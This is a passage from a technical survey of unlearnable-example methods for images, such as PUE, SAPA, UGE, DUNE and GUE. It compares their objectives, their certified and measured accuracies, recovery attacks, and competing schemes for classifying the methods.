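The bounds for η = 0.3 use σ = 0.25, and those for η = 1 use σ = 0.8. PUE has the lowest published bounds, but without the shift, EM's are slightly lower. All are close to the 10% expected from guessing, so the certificate barely distinguishes the methods.

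PUE has a clearer advantage over EM-style noise optimised without weight noise. With surrogates trained alongside the perturbations, the unshifted bound at η = 0.3 was 14.27% for PUE and 15.75% for the EM-style noise.

In ordinary training on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 reached 10.62% accuracy with PUE, 11.89% with EM and 12.95% with OPS. On 100 ImageNet classes, the figures were 4.56%, 4.84% and 22.32%. On CIFAR-100, they were 2.62%, 2.49% and 1.57%. PUE's 2.62% exceeds every bound certified for it on CIFAR-100, all of which were 1.7% or lower, so even ordinary training can produce a network that the certificate doesn't cover.

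Other training methods exceeded the CIFAR-10 bounds by much more. Accuracy on PUE data was 24.66% with Mixup and 35.33% with Fast AutoAugment, which applies automatically chosen combinations of augmentations. EM protected the data better in both cases, with accuracies of 17.79% and 22.71%. Adversarial training gave 85.03% on PUE data, the same as on clean pictures.

### Recovery from PUE and other methods

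PUE made it harder to recover accuracy, especially from the surrogate used for the certificate. Fine-tuning on 20% of the clean CIFAR-10 training set raised the PUE surrogate's accuracy only from 10.68% to 12.98%, while it raised an EM surrogate's accuracy from below 15% to nearly 60%.

But a trainer starts from their own network. Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 in the usual way on CIFAR-10 data protected with PUE, then fine-tuned it on the same share of clean images, and accuracy rose from 11.62% to 72.37%. With EM, it rose to 78.55%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy after fine-tuning was 32.19% for PUE and 43.01% for EM. PUE thus reduces the accuracy a trainer can recover through small weight changes, but the recovered CIFAR-10 model is still fairly useful.

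They also fine-tuned on the clean test images themselves to find out whether good weights exist nearby. On CIFAR-10, this gave 99.55% accuracy on those images with PUE and 100% with EM. These figures don't predict accuracy on new images, because the network was trained on the test labels, but they show that nearby weights can do far better than a bound of 13% or 14%.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the recovery tests in 2026 with six kinds of protection: class-wise and sample-wise EM, PUE, OPS, TAP and TUE. They recovered accuracy against all six, more easily on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet. OPS and TUE seemed to resist recovery better on ImageNet, but they had protected the data less well to begin with, so there was less accuracy to recover. Zhang and colleagues, who include two of PUE's designers, warn that the certificate may greatly underestimate what a trainer can achieve.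 They also found that PUE barely affected a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10.

### Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning: the worst nearby weights

Instead of averaging over random weight changes, a protector can prepare for the worst one. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, write this as

$$\min_{\delta}\ \max_{\|v\|_2\le\gamma}\ Q(\theta(\delta)+v)$$

where θ(δ) again stands for the weights trained on the altered data, and *Q* is the quantity that the protector wants to keep low. For unlearnable data, *Q* is the negative of the loss on clean pictures. The inner maximisation therefore looks for nearby weights that classify clean pictures best, and the protector chooses δ so that even these do badly.

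An exact search would be slow, so the method, SAPA, takes one step in the steepest direction:

$$v=\gamma\,\frac{\nabla_\theta Q}{\|\nabla_\theta Q\|_2}$$

This calculation comes from sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for flat regions, where small weight changes hardly raise the loss.

SAPA can be added to existing methods. When it is added to EM, the protector still updates the surrogate and the noise in turn, but shifts the surrogate's weights to a worse nearby point before each round of noise updates. "Worse" presumably means a higher loss on the altered pictures, since EM's objective contains no loss on clean ones. The shift makes the noise less dependent on exact weights, but it isn't the same as preparing the noise for the weights with the best clean accuracy.

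He and colleagues tested the combination on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and a budget of 8/255:

| How the trainer trained | EM (%) | EM with SAPA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 21.2 | 10.9 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 28.9 | 11.3 |
| Mixup | 40.8 | 36.7 |
| Adversarial training | 82.0 | 73.2 |

SAPA helped in every case, most against sharpness-aware minimisation. It also lowered accuracy under error-maximising noise from 11.9% to 9.6%. When only 80% of the images carried EM noise, accuracy fell only slightly, from 87.1% to 83.7%.

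SAPA uses γ = 0.05, while most of the recovery took place within a distance of 1. PUE's random noise is more than 16,000 times as long as SAPA's shift, but a random direction usually does much less harm per unit of length than the worst one. SEM had shown that random changes to the pictures can work better than worst-case changes for preparing noise, but this may not apply to changes in the weights. Wang and colleagues object that SAPA's shift depends on one model and dataset, and may not work with other loss functions. They do not directly compare SAPA and PUE.

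SAPA's class depends on the method it is added to. When it is added to EM, the task loss still determines δ, so the result is input-guided. He et al. also added SAPA to the gradient matching of *Witches' Brew*, and this version is parameter-guided because its objective compares weight gradients.

### Flatness as a measure of unlearnability

Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, use small weight changes to measure protection, without making new perturbations. They reason that if the loss is nearly flat around a network's weights, an update hardly changes the loss, so the network learns little. Their measure, Sharpness-Aware Learnability (SAL), looks at one layer at a time while the others stay fixed:

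$$\mathrm{SAL}(\theta_l)=\max_{\|v\|_2\le\gamma}\big|\mathcal{L}(\theta_l+v)-\mathcal{L}(\theta_l)\big|$$

Here θₗ stands for the weights of layer *l*, and 𝓛 is the loss on the training data. The search for *v* takes ten steps, again with γ = 0.05.

Ye and colleagues then turn SAL into a score for a whole dataset, the Unlearnable Distance (UD). They train one network on clean data and sort its SAL values at each epoch into a high and a low group. The threshold is the average of the two groups' centres over all epochs, and parameters with an SAL above it count as learnable. The UD is the average number of learnable parameters when training on protected data, divided by the number when training on clean data, so a lower UD means stronger protection. For EM on CIFAR-10, the averages per layer were 0.62 on protected data and 3.32 on clean data, which gives a UD of 0.187.

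The next table compares the UD with clean test accuracy for ResNet-18:

| Protection | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 UD | ImageNet-100 accuracy (%) | ImageNet-100 UD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 26.52 | 0.187 | 1.20 | 0.011 |
| REM | 30.26 | 0.464 | 4.90 | 1.280 |
| DeepConfuse | 18.51 | 0.301 | 5.00 | 1.828 |
| TAP | 29.85 | 1.639 | 1.20 | 2.269 |
| LSP | 10.23 | 0.343 | 4.40 | 1.796 |
| OPS | 11.98 | 0.157 | 3.30 | 1.430 |

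TAP is unusual in having a UD above 1 on CIFAR-10. Ye and colleagues conclude that its data are not truly unlearnable, because the network keeps learning the wrong things from them. This agrees with the evidence that TAP attaches real class features to wrong labels.

The ImageNet results are harder to explain this way. Five of the six methods have a UD above 1 even though they hold accuracy to 5% or less. LSP and OPS, unlike TAP, do not use features of another class. Ye and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's richer images may be responsible. The UD also changes in the wrong direction under adversarial training. For EM it falls from 0.187 to 0.120, which would mean stronger protection, yet adversarial training is known to restore most of the accuracy on EM data.

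The published UD scores for TAP and OPS on other architectures are also inconsistent with the definition, because they use ResNet-18's clean count as the divisor instead of the count for the same architecture. Using the matching count raises the UD from 0.34 to 1.64 for OPS on ResNet-50 and from 0.58 to 1.69 for TAP on a vision transformer. This removes the downward trend that Ye and colleagues report for TAP on stronger models. The UD may help describe how a network trains on protected data, but it can't replace clean test accuracy.

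### One picture, several tasks

Ye and colleagues' multi-task result does not depend on these measures. They trained a ResNet-based model on Taskonomy, a dataset of images labelled for many tasks. The model learned four tasks at once: recognising the type of scene, finding keypoints, estimating depth and segmenting the image. Existing perturbations, including EM, OPS and AR, hardly reduced its performance on any of them, even scene recognition.

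A shortcut to a class label doesn't help a network predict depth or segments, so the perturbations' failure on those tasks is unsurprising. But they were easy to tell apart by class and could have spoiled scene recognition. The other three tasks probably prevented this by forcing the shared network to learn real image features, which scene recognition could then use.

Making EM noise with the combined loss of several tasks didn't solve the problem. Ye and colleagues attribute this partly to conflicts between the tasks, since a change that lowers one loss may raise another. A protector who tests only classification may therefore overestimate the protection against a trainer who uses the same images for a different task.

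### The price of robustness to weight changes

PUE offers a bound that none of the gradient-based methods provides and some extra resistance to small weight changes, but both require many noisy copies of the surrogate. Making PUE noise for CIFAR-10 took about 40 GPU hours at σ = 0.25 and a quarter of an hour at σ = 0.05. At σ = 0.3 or more, training did not converge in a reasonable time. Certifying one surrogate took about another GPU hour on CIFAR-10 and 26.4 GPU hours on ImageNet.

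The protector could certify a larger η by adding more weight noise, but too much noise damages the surrogate and lowers the measured accuracies, which makes the bound look better than it is. To extend the bound from a sample of test pictures to new ones, the protector also has to add a margin. Wang and colleagues give this margin as five percentage points for 5,000 pictures, which is more than the certified accuracy on CIFAR-100.

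SAPA needs less computation because it uses one calculated shift in the weights instead of many random ones. He and colleagues found it more efficient than an ensemble of surrogates for attacks on chosen test pictures and for backdoors, which make a network misclassify pictures that contain a hidden trigger. They left unlearnable data out of this comparison because an ensemble would be too slow when every training picture needs a perturbation.

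For simple models, a formula can replace the sampling. *UTOPIA* (2026), a method for tabular data, calculates how training on protected data limits the weights a linear classifier gives to the clean features. It uses this limit to derive an upper bound on the classifier's expected clean accuracy when normally distributed noise is added to its weights. Deep networks have no comparably simple description of training, so this bound does not apply to the image classifiers that PUE targets.

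## Hybrid guidance: combining several spaces

PUE and SAPA prepare the data for trainers whose weights differ from the surrogate's. Ungeneralizable Examples (UGE) uses such differences to let one network, which Ye and Wang call authorised, learn from the data while others fail. It is the only image-classification method that Li and colleagues place in the hybrid class. The protector fixes the authorised network's architecture and starting weights. Any network that differs in either is unauthorised, even another ResNet-18 with different random starting weights. The authorised user needs no special software or training procedure.

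### The four terms of UGE

The protector trains a generator, a network that turns a picture into its altered version. No pixel value may change by more than 0.04, which is about 10 colour levels if the values run from 0 to 1. The generator minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{gm}+\lambda_{fd}\,(\ell_{feat}+\ell_{tri})+\lambda_{ud}\,\mathcal{L}_{ud}$$

**Gradient matching.** The protector first trains the authorised network on clean pictures and saves its weights θₜ at several epochs. For each saved copy, the first term compares the weight gradients from the original and altered pictures:

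$$\mathcal{L}_{gm}=1-\cos\big(\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(f(x;\theta_t),y),\ \nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta;\theta_t),y)\big)$$

If the gradients point the same way throughout training, the model's weights should follow roughly the same path on the altered images as on the originals. Fowl and colleagues' gradient alignment also compares weight gradients, but uses the comparison to push training in a harmful direction.

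**Distance from the original.** With *u* and *u′* for the CLIP features of the original and altered pictures, scaled to length one, the second term is

$$\ell_{feat}=-\|u-u'\|^2$$

Minimising the objective moves the altered image's features away from the original's. Ye and Wang first formulate the problem using an error-minimising loss for unauthorised networks, then use CLIP features because they consider two-level optimisation inefficient.

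**A wrong description.** CLIP also turns text into feature vectors, which lie in the same space as those of pictures. The protector encodes a caption such as "A photo of a frog" for every class and finds the wrong caption that is least similar to the original picture. With *v*⁻ for this caption and *v*⁺ for the correct one, the third term is

$$\ell_{tri}=\|u'-v^-\|^2+\max\big(0,\ \alpha-\|u'-v^+\|^2\big)$$

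The first part pulls the picture towards the wrong caption, and the second pushes it away from the correct one. The second part applies only when the picture and correct caption are within a squared distance of α = 0.1, which for unit vectors means a cosine similarity above 0.95. CLIP's vectors for a picture and its caption are usually much further apart, so the second part of the formula as printed probably has no effect.

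**Resistance to distillation.** In distillation, a trainer teaches a new network to reproduce another network's predicted probabilities. An unauthorised trainer could use the authorised network as the teacher, which the last term tries to prevent:

$$\mathcal{L}_{ud}=\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)-\omega\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x+\delta),f'(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here *f′* is an unauthorised network with random weights. The KL term measures how much the two networks' probabilities differ. The protector keeps both networks fixed and looks for altered pictures that the authorised network classifies correctly but the two networks disagree on.

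| Term | What it uses | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | Weight gradients of the authorised network | Parameter |
| Distance from the original | CLIP features of two pictures | Latent |
| Wrong description | CLIP features of a picture and captions | Latent |
| Resistance to distillation | Task loss and class probabilities | Input |

Under Li and colleagues' wider definition of latent guidance, which includes class probabilities, the last term would be partly latent-guided.

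### Tests with fewer terms

Ye and Wang trained networks on CIFAR-10 data made with different parts of the objective. The table gives clean test accuracy for the authorised ResNet-18 and for a ResNet-18 with other starting weights:

| Terms used | Authorised network (%) | Other network, ordinary training (%) | Other network, distillation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean pictures) | 95.05 | 95.05 | 95.41 |
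| Both CLIP terms | 22.59 | 22.44 | 21.48 |
| Distillation term | 94.52 | 88.07 | 84.07 |
| Gradient matching and both CLIP terms | 94.34 | 45.95 | 87.10 |
| All four | 93.89 | 26.12 | 35.23 |

The CLIP terms alone degrade the data for every network, including the authorised one. Adding gradient matching restores the authorised network's accuracy almost completely, but it also raises the accuracy of unauthorised networks. The accuracy of ResNetC-32, another unauthorised network, rose from 22.39% to 75.07%. Matching the gradients of one network evidently preserves features that other networks can use.

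The distillation term blocks distillation and also lowers the other ResNet-18's accuracy under ordinary training by about 20 points. But the full objective protects slightly less well than the CLIP terms alone, so the benefit of combining the spaces is selective access.

Ye and Wang never test the CLIP terms separately, so the contribution of the wrong description is unknown. They also don't remove gradient matching while keeping the other three terms, so it is unclear whether the distillation term helps the authorised network too. Their experiments cover ordinary training and distillation, but not adversarial training or compression.

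### Conflicting terms and their weights

Leaving the image unchanged (δ = 0) matches the two gradients perfectly, but it also makes the distance between the CLIP features zero, the worst possible value for the second term. The generator therefore must change CLIP's features a lot while changing the authorised network's gradients only a little. A larger noise limit gives it more freedom, but Ye and Wang found that it lowers the authorised network's accuracy.

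The weights set how much of one aim the protector gives up for another, as in the earlier example where changing λ reversed a pixel's direction. They also have to balance terms with different ranges. The gradient term lies between 0 and 2 and the squared distance between CLIP features lies between 0 and 4, but the KL term has no upper limit. If the KL term's weight is too large, the generator could keep increasing the disagreement between the two networks and neglect the other terms. Li and colleagues' version of the objective omits all the weights, as well as the cross-entropy in the last term.

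Settings that suit one dataset can have different side effects on another. Ye and Wang used the same weights for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the distillation term lowered the accuracy of MobileNetV2, a small network, under both distillation and ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, it lowered the network's accuracy from 63.52% to 26.94% under distillation but raised it from 22.05% to 32.11% under ordinary training. For TinyImageNet, they raised λ_ud from 0.1 to 1 and reduced ω from 0.1 to 0.01, which multiplied the cross-entropy weight by ten and left the KL weight unchanged.

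The conflict grows when several networks need access, because the protector then has to match the gradients of each. The next table gives CIFAR-10 results with one, two or three authorised ResNet-18 networks that differ in their starting weights:

| Authorised networks | Their average accuracy (%) | Unauthorised plain convolutional network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.89 | 26.46 |
| 2 | 93.55 | 43.28 |
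| 3 | 90.09 | 72.42 |

The unauthorised network reaches 86.57% on clean pictures, so most of the protection is gone with three authorised networks. Pictures that suit several starting points probably suit most others too.

Protection also weakened when two parties each altered half of the classes without sharing data, as in federated learning. The authorised ResNet-18 reached 93.44% on the combined data, but an unauthorised one reached 69.60%, compared with 26.12% when one party altered all the classes.

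### Who has the key

Ye and Wang assume that unauthorised trainers can obtain the authorised network, including its parameters. Someone with the starting weights could train that network as the authorised user does, and someone with the finished network would not need to train at all. UGE's selective access therefore depends on keeping both sets of weights secret. The distillation term is most useful against a trainer who can obtain the finished network's predictions but cannot copy the network itself.

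A later method gives one model exclusive use of a picture without a sum of competing losses. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Catch-Only-One*, use the fact that a network's first layer hardly responds to certain changes in its input. If the matrix *W* describes this layer, the protector finds perpendicular directions that *W* stretches by at most a small factor τ, puts them in the columns of *V* and combines them with random numbers *z*:

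$$\delta=Vz,\qquad \|W\delta\|\le\tau\|z\|$$

The perturbation δ has little effect on the authorised network, but it disrupts other networks because they are insensitive to different directions. On ImageNet, altering the pictures lowered the authorised ResNet-50's accuracy only from 80.3% to 80.2%, while four other networks classified at most 0.1% of the altered pictures correctly. Altering a picture takes about a tenth of a millisecond.

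This method controls which finished model can process a picture, whereas UGE controls which network can learn from it. Its output is deliberately unreadable to people, so it is unsuitable for photographs meant for sharing. In the one retraining test in *Catch-Only-One*, networks fine-tuned for three epochs on altered CIFAR-10 pictures stayed near 10% accuracy on other altered pictures. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a broader survey of protective perturbations, still lists model-dependent learnability as a direction for future research.

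### DUNE: two kinds of change, one kind of guidance

A method can also combine different ways of changing a picture. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, do this with DUNE, which adds a fine pattern δₛ and a colour shift δ_c:

$$x'=x+\delta_s+\delta_c$$

To make the pattern, the protector assigns each class a target label three places further down the class list, so the target for cats in CIFAR-10 is "frog". The released image keeps its correct label. The protector then takes 30 signed steps that lower a pretrained network's cross-entropy for the target label, keeping the perturbation within the usual 8/255. This procedure closely resembles TAP.

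The colour shift adds a separate constant to each of the red, green and blue channels, and all pictures of a class get the same three constants. The protector finds them by particle swarm optimisation, which needs no gradients. Ten candidate settings move through the range of possible shifts for ten rounds, each drawn towards its own best setting so far and the best so far among all ten. The search tries to minimise the cross-entropy for the same shifted label plus a penalty for changes that are too visible.

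Both parts use an ensemble of five pretrained models, all checkpoints of one ResNet-18, and average their gradients or losses. These checkpoints, like SEP's, only determine which surrogates the protector uses.

DUNE is input-guided under the deletion test, because removing the cross-entropy leaves nothing to guide the fine pattern and only the visibility penalty for the colour shift. Neither objective includes a feature distance, although Wang and colleagues describe the method as moving features towards the shifted classes.

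The domain in which a method changes an image is separate from what guides the change. DUNE perturbs images in two domains, space and colour, but takes its guidance only from the task loss. On a CIFAR-10 image, its colour shift changes all 1,024 pixels in a channel by the same amount, while its spatial perturbation can vary from pixel to pixel. TUE uses a single kind of pixel noise, guided by both internal features and a pattern in the input.

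The fine pattern and the uniform colour shift are exactly perpendicular only if the pattern averages zero in each channel, which the objective does not require. Wang and colleagues still expect the two to complement each other, because filters that remove fine detail leave the colour shift largely intact.

### Combination or more change?

DUNE tests this in an ablation on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. The ablation covers ordinary training, adversarial training, greyscale conversion, JPEG compression and COIN, a random image transformation developed to counter blur-based protection such as CUDA's.

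| Parts used | Ordinary training (%) | Adversarial training (%) | Greyscale (%) | JPEG (%) | COIN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | 28.59 | 78.91 | 18.68 | 80.66 | 78.43 |
| Colour | 32.41 | 42.47 | 70.93 | 47.25 | 25.29 |
| Pattern and colour | 26.28 | 40.70 | 17.99 | 42.54 | 28.22 |
| Pattern and ensemble | 12.77 | 77.50 | 9.82 | 80.65 | 70.26 |
| Colour and ensemble | 20.70 | 28.96 | 64.44 | 31.93 | 17.37 |
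| All three | 12.54 | 24.41 | 11.85 | 31.18 | 18.37 |

The pattern withstands greyscale conversion, but the colour shift does not. The colour shift holds up much better than the pattern against the other three countermeasures, so each compensates for the other's weaknesses when they are combined.

Combining the two parts seems to add little beyond letting each cover the cases where it is stronger. Taking the better part in each column, both with the ensemble, gives an average accuracy of 20.17%, compared with 19.67% for the full method. Wang and colleagues describe the two parts as coupled and not simply added together, but these results look much like what two independent patterns would produce. The ensemble has a clear effect of its own, lowering average accuracy from 31.15% to 19.67% when both parts are present.

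The ablation doesn't keep the total change constant. The 8-level limit applies only to the fine pattern, while DUNE's visibility penalty allows a signal-to-noise ratio as low as 20 decibels, or a root-mean-square change of about 25 colour levels. Its two other measures of visual similarity may restrict the colour shift further. Adversarial training at a radius of 8 levels cannot undo a larger colour shift, so part of DUNE's robustness may come from the size of the change, as it did with CUDA.

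One experiment suggests that size isn't the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues replaced the colour shift with Region-k noise, another low-frequency pattern. After JPEG compression, ResNet-18 reached about 81% accuracy, no lower than with the fine pattern alone, while DUNE held it to 28.88%. The kind of change evidently matters, but the paper does not report whether the colour shift and the Region-k noise were equally large. A fairer test would apply the same overall limit to a fine pattern, a colour shift and a mixture of both.

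A trainer can also combine countermeasures. Normalising each colour channel of every picture removes much of a uniform shift, and JPEG compression then removes much of the fine pattern. Together they raised ResNet-18's accuracy on DUNE data to 67.97%, more than twice the accuracy with JPEG alone. This is still below the 79% to 82% for six older methods under the same treatment.

### The price of several parts

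UGE needs the authorised network's training history, CLIP, a second network and a generator, which takes 50 epochs to train on CIFAR-10 and 100 on CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet. Gradient matching requires the mixed derivatives that make other parameter-guided methods slow. The protector also has to choose weights for the terms, and the CIFAR-100 results suggest that each dataset needs its own check.

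DUNE avoids competing guidance terms but still has several settings to tune. On CIFAR-10, the fine patterns took about 0.35 hours to make and the colour shifts took 0.96 hours, even though each class needs only three colour values. The colour search doesn't use gradients, so for each class it has to try 100 settings on 1,000 pictures and five checkpoints, a total of 500,000 forward passes. On 100 ImageNet classes, the colour search took 7.6 hours and the patterns took 1.4 hours.

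## Methods whose class is disputed, and other ways to classify them

Li and colleagues call five image-classification methods parameter-guided: PUE, GUE, 14A, ARMOR, and AUE and AAP, which they count as one method. Under the deletion test, only GUE is parameter-guided. PUE is input-guided because only the task loss determines its noise. ASR, which they place in the latent class, is also input-guided.

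### GUE: a game between a generator and a classifier

Liu, Wang and Gao (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator*, treat the two-level problem as a Stackelberg game. The protector moves first by choosing the noise, and the trainer responds by fitting a network to the altered pictures. A generator network computes the noise for each picture.

Solving the game directly would require second derivatives, so Liu and colleagues use an approximation that needs only first derivatives. Let *w* stand for the generator's weights and θ for the classifier's. At each step, the protector trains a copy of the classifier for ten updates on the altered pictures, which gives the weights θ₁₀, and measures how far the loss on those pictures has fallen:

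$$\hat q(w,\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{altered}}(w,\theta)-\mathcal{L}_{\text{altered}}(w,\theta_{10})$$

The protector then adjusts the original classifier's weights so that it does badly on clean pictures, while keeping this difference small. It updates the generator only to reduce the difference. If both updates succeed, the classifier fails on clean pictures, and further training on the altered ones would barely lower its loss.

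This comparison makes GUE parameter-guided. If the ten updates left the weights unchanged, the two losses would cancel and the generator would get no gradient, whereas EM's noise would still follow the task loss. Li and colleagues' printed formula for GUE omits the comparison. Like EM's, it consists of two nested minimisations of one loss, which would make GUE input-guided.

Cross-entropy was unsuitable for measuring the damage on clean images because it has no upper limit and its gradients grew about a hundred times larger than those of the replacement that Liu and colleagues chose. They maximise the log-probability of the least likely wrong class, which is highest when the correct class has zero probability and all the others are equally likely.

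GUE reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.36% to 13.25%, and the accuracy of four other networks was between 12.97% and 14.68%. A generator trained on only 60% of the images still limited accuracy to about 20% when used to perturb all of them. The trained generator can perturb a new image in one pass without a label, although training it requires labels.

Liu and colleagues prove that the game has an equilibrium. They add that, for a suitable loss, the equilibrium noise gives the trainer the lowest possible clean test accuracy. The generator evidently falls short of this optimum, since EM reduced accuracy further, to 10.16%, in the same test. Adversarial training at 4/255 raised accuracy on GUE data to 76.96%. A version of the game with an adversarially trained classifier lowered this to 52.79%, but REM lowered it further, to 44.91%.

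### AUE and AAP: stronger augmentation

TUE adds a contrastive loss because EM noise barely affects contrastive learning. *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (Wang, Zhu and Gao, 2024) keeps the task loss and changes the augmentation instead.

Ordinary training with labels uses mild crops and flips, while contrastive learning also uses strong resized crops, colour changes and conversion to greyscale. AUE puts these stronger changes, written π, into EM's alternating minimisation:

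$$\min_{\theta}\ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(\pi(x+\delta);\theta),\,y\big)$$

AAP does the same for error-maximising noise, both when it trains the surrogate on clean pictures and when it makes the noise.

To explain the effect, Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on clean images with labels and strong augmentation, and found that the contrastive loss fell along with the cross-entropy. A surrogate trained this way therefore resembles one trained by contrastive learning, so noise that misleads one should partly mislead the other.

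After SimCLR training on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 52.4% with AUE and 39.1% with the targeted version of AAP, compared with 91.3% on clean images. After ordinary training, it was 18.9% with AUE and 9.2% with AAP. On 100 ImageNet classes, AUE held accuracy to 7.5% or less under ordinary training and four contrastive algorithms. Making the noise for CIFAR-10 took 2.7 hours with AUE and 8.5 hours with a version of TUE.

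Greyscale conversion contributes most to AUE. Strengthening greyscale conversion alone lowered accuracy after SimCLR from 83.5% to 58.7%, while strengthening the resized crops alone raised accuracy to 88.7%. This may be because a contrastive trainer converts some pictures to greyscale, which would often remove a shortcut that depends on colour.

AUE and AAP are input-guided because both algorithms update δ with signed steps that follow only the task loss on the augmented image. Augmentation changes the image on which the protector measures the loss, as random crops and flips do in REM, but adds no information about the weights.

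### ARMOR: augmentation and a wider view

*ARMOR* (2025) is designed to protect data from trainers who use ordinary data augmentation, which weakens many kinds of noise. The protector compares data distributions to choose an augmentation strategy for the surrogate, and adds a non-local module to the network. The module lets each position use information from the whole image, rather than just neighbouring pixels as a convolutional filter does. It is meant to compensate for the protector's lack of access to the trainer's process.

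ARMOR outperformed the methods it was compared with on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Mini-ImageNet and the face dataset VGG-Face, with both sample-wise and class-wise noise. It also showed some robustness to adversarial training.

Li and colleagues' objective for ARMOR contains only the task loss on the augmented image, so ARMOR counts as input-guided under the deletion test. The module changes how the surrogate processes the image, but the protector still changes δ to lower the same loss. ARMOR and AUE are therefore closer to each other, and to EM, than either is to GUE.

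### 14A: a generator guided by descriptions

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *One for All*, wanted noise that would work beyond one dataset and one set of labels. Their method, 14A, trains a single generator with CLIP's picture and text features. With *u′* for the altered picture's features, *v*⁻ for the text features of an opposing concept and *v*⁺ for those of a similar one, the objective is

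$$\min_G\ d(u',v^-)-d(u',v^+)$$

where *d* is a distance and *G* the generator. As with UGE's wrong-description term, the protector moves the picture towards a description that does not fit and away from one that does.

14A is latent-guided because both terms of its objective are distances between internal features. Li and colleagues may call it parameter-guided because the formula they print minimises over parameters θ, but those parameters belong to the generator. They determine the noise, as the key does in Learnability Lock, and carry no information about how a trainer's weights would change.

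In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the noise carried over to other datasets, worked regardless of which labels the trainer used, and withstood countermeasures. This breadth relies on what CLIP has already learned, which is why Li and colleagues note that the method is not inherently label-free.

### ASR: probabilities that train only the surrogate

Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Re-thinking Data Availability Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, developed ASR against adversarial training. It alternates between two stages. The protector first changes each picture to lower the surrogate's cross-entropy, without any worst-case changes. It then trains the surrogate adversarially on the altered pictures and adds this term to the surrogate's loss:

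$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(p_k(x)-\frac1K\Big)^2$$

Here *K* is the number of classes and *p*ₖ(*x*) is the surrogate's probability for class *k* on the clean picture. The term is zero when all classes are equally likely. With ten classes, it is 0.09 when one class has probability 1. Minimising it moves the surrogate's predictions on clean pictures towards random guessing, which is how a network trained on unlearnable data should behave.

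ASR is input-guided because its updates to δ use cross-entropy alone. Li and colleagues call it latent-guided because they count predicted probabilities as latent information, but the probability term affects only the surrogate's weights. That term may still make the surrogate much more useful.

With adversarial training at 4/255 on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 reached 23.12% accuracy on ASR data and 48.16% on REM data. This fits the SEM experiments, in which the robustness also came from the adversarially trained surrogate. Like SEM, ASR protected poorly against DenseNet-121, which reached 72.42% on ASR data and 83.27% on clean images.

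Fang and colleagues also argue that noise guided only by features cannot protect data in classification tasks. EntF had no effect in their tests, but Liu and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy by about 12 points under adversarial training at 4/255. MI-UE has since provided a counterexample to the general claim by reducing CIFAR-10 accuracy to about chance.

### Error, distribution or representation

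Zhang and colleagues (May 2026) sort unlearnable-data methods into three groups. Error-based methods raise or lower a surrogate model's training error. Distribution-based methods, such as OPS and CUDA, add patterns that networks learn easily, and use no gradients. Representation-based methods move an image's features away from those of the original or towards those of a target. The scheme has no group for methods guided by model weights or by mixed objectives.

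Zhang and colleagues do not always follow these definitions. They say Unlearnable Clusters moves pictures towards wrong cluster centres, which is their definition of a representation-based method, but they list it as error-minimising. They also list UGE as error-minimising, although they describe its effect as a contradiction between features. They define distribution-based patterns as derived from the protected dataset, but LSP and AR make theirs from random numbers and use only the pictures' labels.

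*Adversarial Attacks for Good* (August 2026), which covers unlearnable data as one of five kinds of visual protection, introduced a third scheme. It groups methods into error-based optimisation, training-guided protection, structured shortcuts and generative unlearnable examples. Unlike the other three groups, the generative group is defined by what the trainer wants to build, such as an image generator that imitates an artist's style.

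Training-guided protection, the broadest group, covers methods that model what unauthorised training will learn, including EntF, NTGA, *Unlearnable Clusters*, PUE, GUE and AUE. ARMOR is in the error-based group, although, like AUE, it chooses δ by lowering the task loss on augmented images. REM is also in the error-based group, although it simulates the trainer's adversarial training.

The table compares the published classes with the results of the deletion test. ASR probably appears as M³ in the May scheme and as TSM-UE in the August scheme, so the table uses those entries for it.

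| Method | Four-space scheme, as published | Deletion test | May 2026 scheme | August 2026 scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearnable Clusters | Latent | Latent | Error-minimising | Training-guided |
| TUE | Latent | Hybrid | Error-minimising | Training-guided |
| UGE | Hybrid | Hybrid | Error-minimising | Not listed |
| 14A | Parameter | Latent | Representation-based | Training-guided |
| GUE | Parameter | Parameter | Error-maximising | Training-guided |
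| AUE | Parameter | Input | Error-minimising | Training-guided |
| AAP | Parameter | Input | Error-maximising | Training-guided |
| ARMOR | Parameter | Input | Error-minimising | Error-based |
| PUE | Parameter | Input | Error-minimising | Training-guided |
| ASR | Latent | Input | Error-minimising | Error-based |
| OPS and CUDA | Input | Input | Distribution-based | Structured shortcuts |

If error-based and distribution-based methods count as input-guided, and representation-based methods as latent-guided, the published four-space classes conflict with the May scheme for ten of the twelve methods. After the deletion test, only *Unlearnable Clusters*, TUE, UGE and GUE remain in conflict. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from where Li and colleagues placed particular methods rather than from the idea of sorting by guidance.

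### Predicting labels and surrogates

A useful class should let a protector predict something about a method before any experiment, such as whether it needs labels. An input-guided method should need labels, because both a classification loss and a pattern that differs between classes require them. A protector can't make the same prediction for a latent-guided method, because EntF and MI-UE need labels while *Unlearnable Clusters* and 14A do not.

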